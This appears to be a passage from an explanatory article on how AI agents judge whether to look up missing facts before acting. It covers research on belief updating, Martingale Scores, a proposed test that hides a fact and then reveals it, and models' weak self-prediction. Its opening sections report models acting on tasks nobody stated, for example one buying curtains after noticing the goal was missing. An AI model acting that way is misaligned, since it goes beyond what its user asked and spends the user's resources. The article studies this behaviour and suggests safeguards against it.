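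The models were more likely to act when the situation suggested an obvious next step. For example, if an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open it. In household situations with such a cue, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. A cue makes the next step easy to predict, but doesn't show that the user wants it.

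Some of the models clearly noticed that the task was missing or unclear. DeepSeek acknowledged this in its written reasoning 92–96% of the time when it acted. In one shopping example, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, then assumed the user must want grey curtains because it had just selected them, and bought them. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the gap in only 1–3% of its actions, but its visible reasoning was usually very short, so it may have noticed more often.

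Some actions are useful whatever the user wants, so acting without knowing the task isn't always a mistake. Liu and colleagues had another model judge which actions depended on the missing goal. It classified all 920 shopping actions that DeepSeek took after acknowledging the goal was missing as dependent on it. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6-Sol are based on only about 50 of its 2,717 actions, so it is hard to tell how many of the rest were risky. The test also couldn't harm anyone, and a model might be more careful with real money.

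Liu and colleagues suggest that this behaviour comes from training. Developers often train agents to imitate recorded examples of successful work. If a recording ends with a purchase, a model can learn to predict that purchase by checking the product against the request, or just by noticing that shoppers usually buy once they have selected all the options. Both methods give the right prediction, so training doesn't favour checking the request.

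They looked for signs of this by training seven open models on such recordings. As training went on, the models paid less attention to the task description and more to the current situation. When the researchers changed the task, the models increasingly repeated the recorded action even though it no longer fitted. Teaching a model to restate the task first didn't solve this. One model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

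This supports their explanation, but they present it only as a possibility. The seven models have at most 32 billion parameters, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on GPT-5.6-Sol's training. Attention is also an imperfect measure of what a model uses. More reasoning may not help, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort in the REVOIR tests.

Liu and colleagues also tried changing the training. A recorded action should become harder to predict when the task changes, and their method penalises the model if this effect is weaker than before training. Qwen3-8B's success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%, and it repeated unsuitable actions less often. The gain is modest, so a firm shouldn't rely on training alone to make a billing agent stop when a necessary fact is missing. It could also have the payment software reject any payment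 with a required field left blank.

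## Testing an agent's estimates against what turns up

An agent's estimate of how much an unseen fact matters depends on its beliefs, and a small error in a belief can reverse the decision to look. Suppose the billing agent puts the chance that an invoice is invalid at 2%, when it is really 5%. If p is the agent's estimate and is below the 9.1% decision threshold, the agent will value the ledger check, which flags 80% of invalid invoices and 5% of valid ones, at:

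$$100\times0.8\,p-10\times0.05\,(1-p)=80.5p-0.5$$

The check is worth 3.525 per invoice at the true rate of 5%, but an agent that estimates 2% values it at only 1.11. If the check costs 2, that agent wrongly skips it and gives up 1.525 per invoice. An agent that estimates 6% would value the check at 4.33 and might pay 4 for it, which is more than it is worth.

Many errors in the estimate do no harm, however. At a cost of 2, the agent would run the check for any estimate between about 3.1% and 25.4%, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact. Someone still has to test whether it is good enough.

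### Do the agent's beliefs fit together?

The easiest test is for coherence, and the agent can take it before it looks anything up. The average of the beliefs it expects to have later, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal its present belief. This follows from the rules of probability:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,P(s\mid x)=\sum_x P(s,x)=P(s)$$

The ledger check has an 8.75% chance of producing a flag, which would raise the agent's belief to 45.7%, and a 91.25% chance of producing no flag, which would lower it to 1.1%. Weighted by these chances, the average is 4% + 1% = 5%, which should and does equal the agent's belief before the check. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

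Suppose instead that the agent starts at 5% but predicts a belief of 50% after a flag and 3% without one. These average 7.1%, not 5%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. It would value the check at 1.61, less than half the correct amount. An agent that asks a language model for each of these beliefs separately can easily make this mistake, so its program should compare the average with the starting belief every time.

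The property can also be tested on beliefs the agent actually went on to hold. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line that predicts the change from the earlier belief, b:

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+M\,b+\text{error},\qquad M=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b,\,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

The slope M is the *Martingale Score*. If the average change is zero whatever the starting belief, the starting belief can't predict the change and M is zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call *entrenchment*. For example, if M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves, on average, 5 percentage points further upward than one that starts at 30%. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move against their initial lean, which suggests overreaction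 to new evidence.

### Entrenchment and overreaction

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions to accept or reject research papers. The models reasoned step by step, and another model estimated the belief expressed at each step. These are the scores without any special instructions:

| Model | Forecasting | Opinions | Paper decisions |
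|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning, including versions with other instructions, 51 were positive. Each score covers a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling models to question their first opinion made little difference overall.

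A positive score doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad, because good reasoning should push an overly cautious first answer further in the same direction. It therefore matters whether the score is linked to accuracy, which He and colleagues measured with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On forecasting questions, setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those near 0.04 did worse. The researchers did not establish the same link for paper decisions, perhaps because those decisions are inconsistent.

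Models can also change their beliefs without learning anything. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had small models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while seeing their earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the average probability of each option should have stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did training the model to match its own later probabilities.

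Models may instead overreact when they receive new data. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose laboratory experiments in batches, seeing each batch's results before choosing the next. All five overreacted to the results. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

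Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the Martingale Score. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs exactly, and random errors in measuring them make a rational agent seem to overreact. If an error makes one belief look too high, the next measurement will probably be lower, so the belief seems to swing back. For a rational agent, the measured slope is then about:

$$M\approx-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta)+\sigma^2}$$

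Here σ² is the variance of the measurement errors and Var(β) is the variance of the true beliefs. A simulated, perfectly rational agent had an ordinary score of −0.035. The researchers' correction uses the belief before the current one to predict the change, because its measurement error is unrelated to the errors in the change. The corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The language models still overreacted after the correction. Independent measurement errors also can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because such errors would push the score down.

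The models overreacted similarly when the researchers disguised the experiments as choices among cars, animals and trees, where they had no chemical knowledge to abandon. This counts against another possible explanation for a negative score, that the models began with overconfident ideas about chemistry and were right to abandon them.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) gives a simpler example of overreaction. A model with a strong belief in a hypothesis saw 25 facts for it and 25 against, and its belief fell to 0.51, about where it would be if the model had started with no opinion. When a program combined the same evidence with the model's earlier belief in a Bayesian calculation, the result was 0.74. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates move further from the Bayesian ideal as an interaction goes on, so testers should include long tasks.

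Both errors affect the value of a look-up. An agent whose own reasoning has made it too certain will expect a check to change nothing. One that overreacts may act on a flag it should ignore, such as one from the weak check described earlier.

### Why a coherent agent can still be wrong

The agent that believes 2% of invoices are invalid can pass the coherence test even though that starting estimate is wrong. It expects the ledger check to flag 6.5% of invoices, and it would put the chance that an invoice is invalid at 24.6% if flagged and 0.43% if not. Weighted by how often the agent expects each result, these average 2%, which matches its starting estimate.

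Real results would eventually expose the error. The check would flag 8.75% of invoices instead of the 6.5% the agent expects, so the agent's average belief after checking would be about 2.5%. But if the check costs 2, the agent will never run it or see this evidence, because it thinks the check is worth only 1.11. A firm can avoid this by running the check on a random sample of invoices, whatever the agent estimates.

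An agent that never changes its mind also passes the coherence test. Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property is necessary for sound Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. In one of their tests, giving the model five independent answers first reduced the drift, but the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 13 to 20 percentage points. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence in favour of an agent's estimates, though failing it is a reason to distrust them.

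### Hiding a fact and then revealing it

A stronger test is to hide a fact that the firm already has, ask the agent how much it would matter, and then reveal it. No published test appears to do all of this, but the procedure follows from the definition of decision relevance:

1. Pick a past case at random and remove one recorded fact, along with anything else that gives it away.
2. Tell the agent which fact is missing. Ask for its choice, the chance q that learning the fact would change that choice, and the expected gain g before costs.
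3. Give the full case to a fresh copy of the agent, which hasn't seen the forecasts, and record its choice. The original might stick to its first choice in order to seem consistent.
4. Work out what each choice would have earned, given how the case turned out.

Let a₀ be the choice without the fact, a₁ the choice with it, and s the true state. Let C be 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they don't. The actual gain and the two scores are:

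$$G=u(a_1,s)-u(a_0,s)$$

$$\text{change score}=(q-C)^2,\qquad \text{gain score}=(g-G)^2$$

The tester averages each score over many cases, and lower is better. Squared error works well here because forecasting the true average gives the lowest average score, so the agent can't improve its score by exaggerating. The gain in a single case can be negative even when the agent acted correctly, for example, when a false flag makes it hold a valid invoice.

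Suppose a firm hides three facts in turn on 2,000 old invoices, of which 5% are invalid. The agent knows how often each sign appears on valid and invalid invoices, but it believes that only 2% are invalid. The results would be:

| Hidden fact | Forecast chance of a change | Actual changes | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Gain from the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger check result | 6.5% | 8.75% | 1.11 | 3.525 | 3.525 |
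| Whether a delivery confirmation is attached | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Day of arrival | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent forecast less than a third of the actual gain from the ledger check. Its average change score was 0.0803, compared with 0.0798 for an agent with the correct belief, so the change score alone would barely show the problem.

Both of the agent's scores for the delivery confirmation are perfect, because it correctly forecasts that the confirmation won't change its choice. But the confirmation does matter. When it is missing, 13.6% of invoices are invalid, yet the agent raises its estimate that the invoice is invalid only to 5.8% and pays. The test therefore needs the last column, which shows what the agent could have gained by using the fact well. The firm can find the best rule on half of its records and measure the gain on the other half, so that chance patterns don't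 inflate it.

The firm also needs about 270 invoices to detect the agent's error of 2.4. Actual gains from the ledger check range from −10 to 100, so with fewer invoices the error would be less than twice the standard error.

Language models sometimes change their answers even when given the same information, so the tester should also rerun some cases without revealing anything and see how often the choice changes. The hidden facts should include irrelevant ones that sound important. Otherwise, an agent could score well by calling everything relevant.

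### The closest published tests

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, come closest to testing an agent's estimates this way. Before an agent answered a question, a model forecast the agent's chance of success with and without further web searching. The researchers then ran both options several times. Over 1,632 questions, further searching raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points on average, but the benefit varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

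The model's forecasts of that benefit were much worse than assuming the average benefit for every question, with a mean squared error of 0.077 compared with 0.046. Correcting the forecasts with past results made the success probabilities more accurate, but 99.9% of the improvement over a constant forecast came from better estimates of how hard each question was. Even the best correction method explained less than 2% of the variation in the benefit of searching.

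The Brier score can hide this weakness. Let ℓ be the average of the two forecast probabilities and f the difference between them, and let ℓ* and Δ be the true values. Ning and colleagues show that the expected score is:

$$(\ell-\ell^*)^2+\tfrac14(f-\Delta)^2+\text{unavoidable noise}$$

Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance of success without searching and 80% with it, when the true figures are 60% and 90%. It has forecast a third of the true gain from searching, but these errors add only 0.01 to its Brier score. A tester should therefore score the forecast gain separately. Ning and colleagues turned reasoning off for the main forecasts, so a model that reasons first might do better.

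Other tests measure the value of information without asking the agent to forecast it in numbers. *When Should a Language Model Change Its Move?* (2026) hides the position of one piece in a chess-like game and calculates what revealing it is worth to a perfect player. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) runs models with and without a tool to see when the tool helps. It finds that these cases only partly match the ones where the models think they need the tool or choose to use it.

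Tang and colleagues ran their planning tasks with every hidden fact supplied at the start, which separates failing to find information from failing to use it. They scored each plan from 0 (the best possible) to 1 (impossible to carry out). GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans averaged 0.03 when it had all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. On the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions each time but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. A firm could run the same comparison in its own test.

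### Can models predict their own choices?

In the concealment test, an agent has to predict what it would do after learning something, and language models are often bad at this. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They then asked each model what would have to change for it to give the opposite answer, and tried the altered case in a new session.

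On the income task, 97% of the alterations worked, but they were often much larger than necessary. When the models were asked for the smallest alteration that would work, only 36% of their answers did, usually because they changed too little. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed alterations still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so the failures weren't due to random variation in its answers. A billing agent asked how large an invoice must be before it would hold the payment could make the same mistake. It is safer to vary the amount and see when the agent's choice changes.

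*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that records are more useful than introspection. Even when models saw the exact questions they would face, their predictions of their own behaviour correlated at only 0.24 with what they did. When they predicted from a record of their past results, the correlation was 0.19, but a different model given the same record reached 0.28. In experiments by Akke and colleagues, models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, yet they kept choosing options close to those they had already tried.

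A firm should therefore log how often each kind of fact has changed the agent's choice and how much the change improved the outcome. Until the agent's own forecasts are more accurate in the concealment test than the averages from this log, the averages are the better guide to what to look up.

### Facts that nobody recorded

The main limit of the concealment test is that a tester can hide only facts that somebody recorded. Firms tend to record facts that are easy to collect or that they already consider important, so an agent could do well on these and badly on facts that nobody recorded.

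Information is also missing for different reasons in a test than in real use. When a tester hides delivery confirmations at random, a missing confirmation is not evidence about the invoice, but when a supplier fails to send one, its absence is evidence against the invoice. An agent that learned from the test to ignore missing confirmations would pay invoices it should hold.

The tester can partly correct for this by copying the real pattern of missing data, for example by hiding whether the confirmation exists and showing the field as empty for 60% of invalid invoices and 20% of valid ones. But this works only if the firm already knows those rates. The tester can get more direct evidence by taking a random sample of cases in which a fact is really missing, asking the agent for its forecasts, and then paying to find the fact. This costs more, and some facts still can't be found.

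The closest substitute for testing an agent on possibilities nobody has thought of is to replay decisions from before the firm discovered a new kind of fraud. The tester can then check whether the agent's allowance for unknown problems would have limited the loss. But that fraud may have appeared in a language model's training data, so a good result wouldn't show that the model could handle the next new kind.
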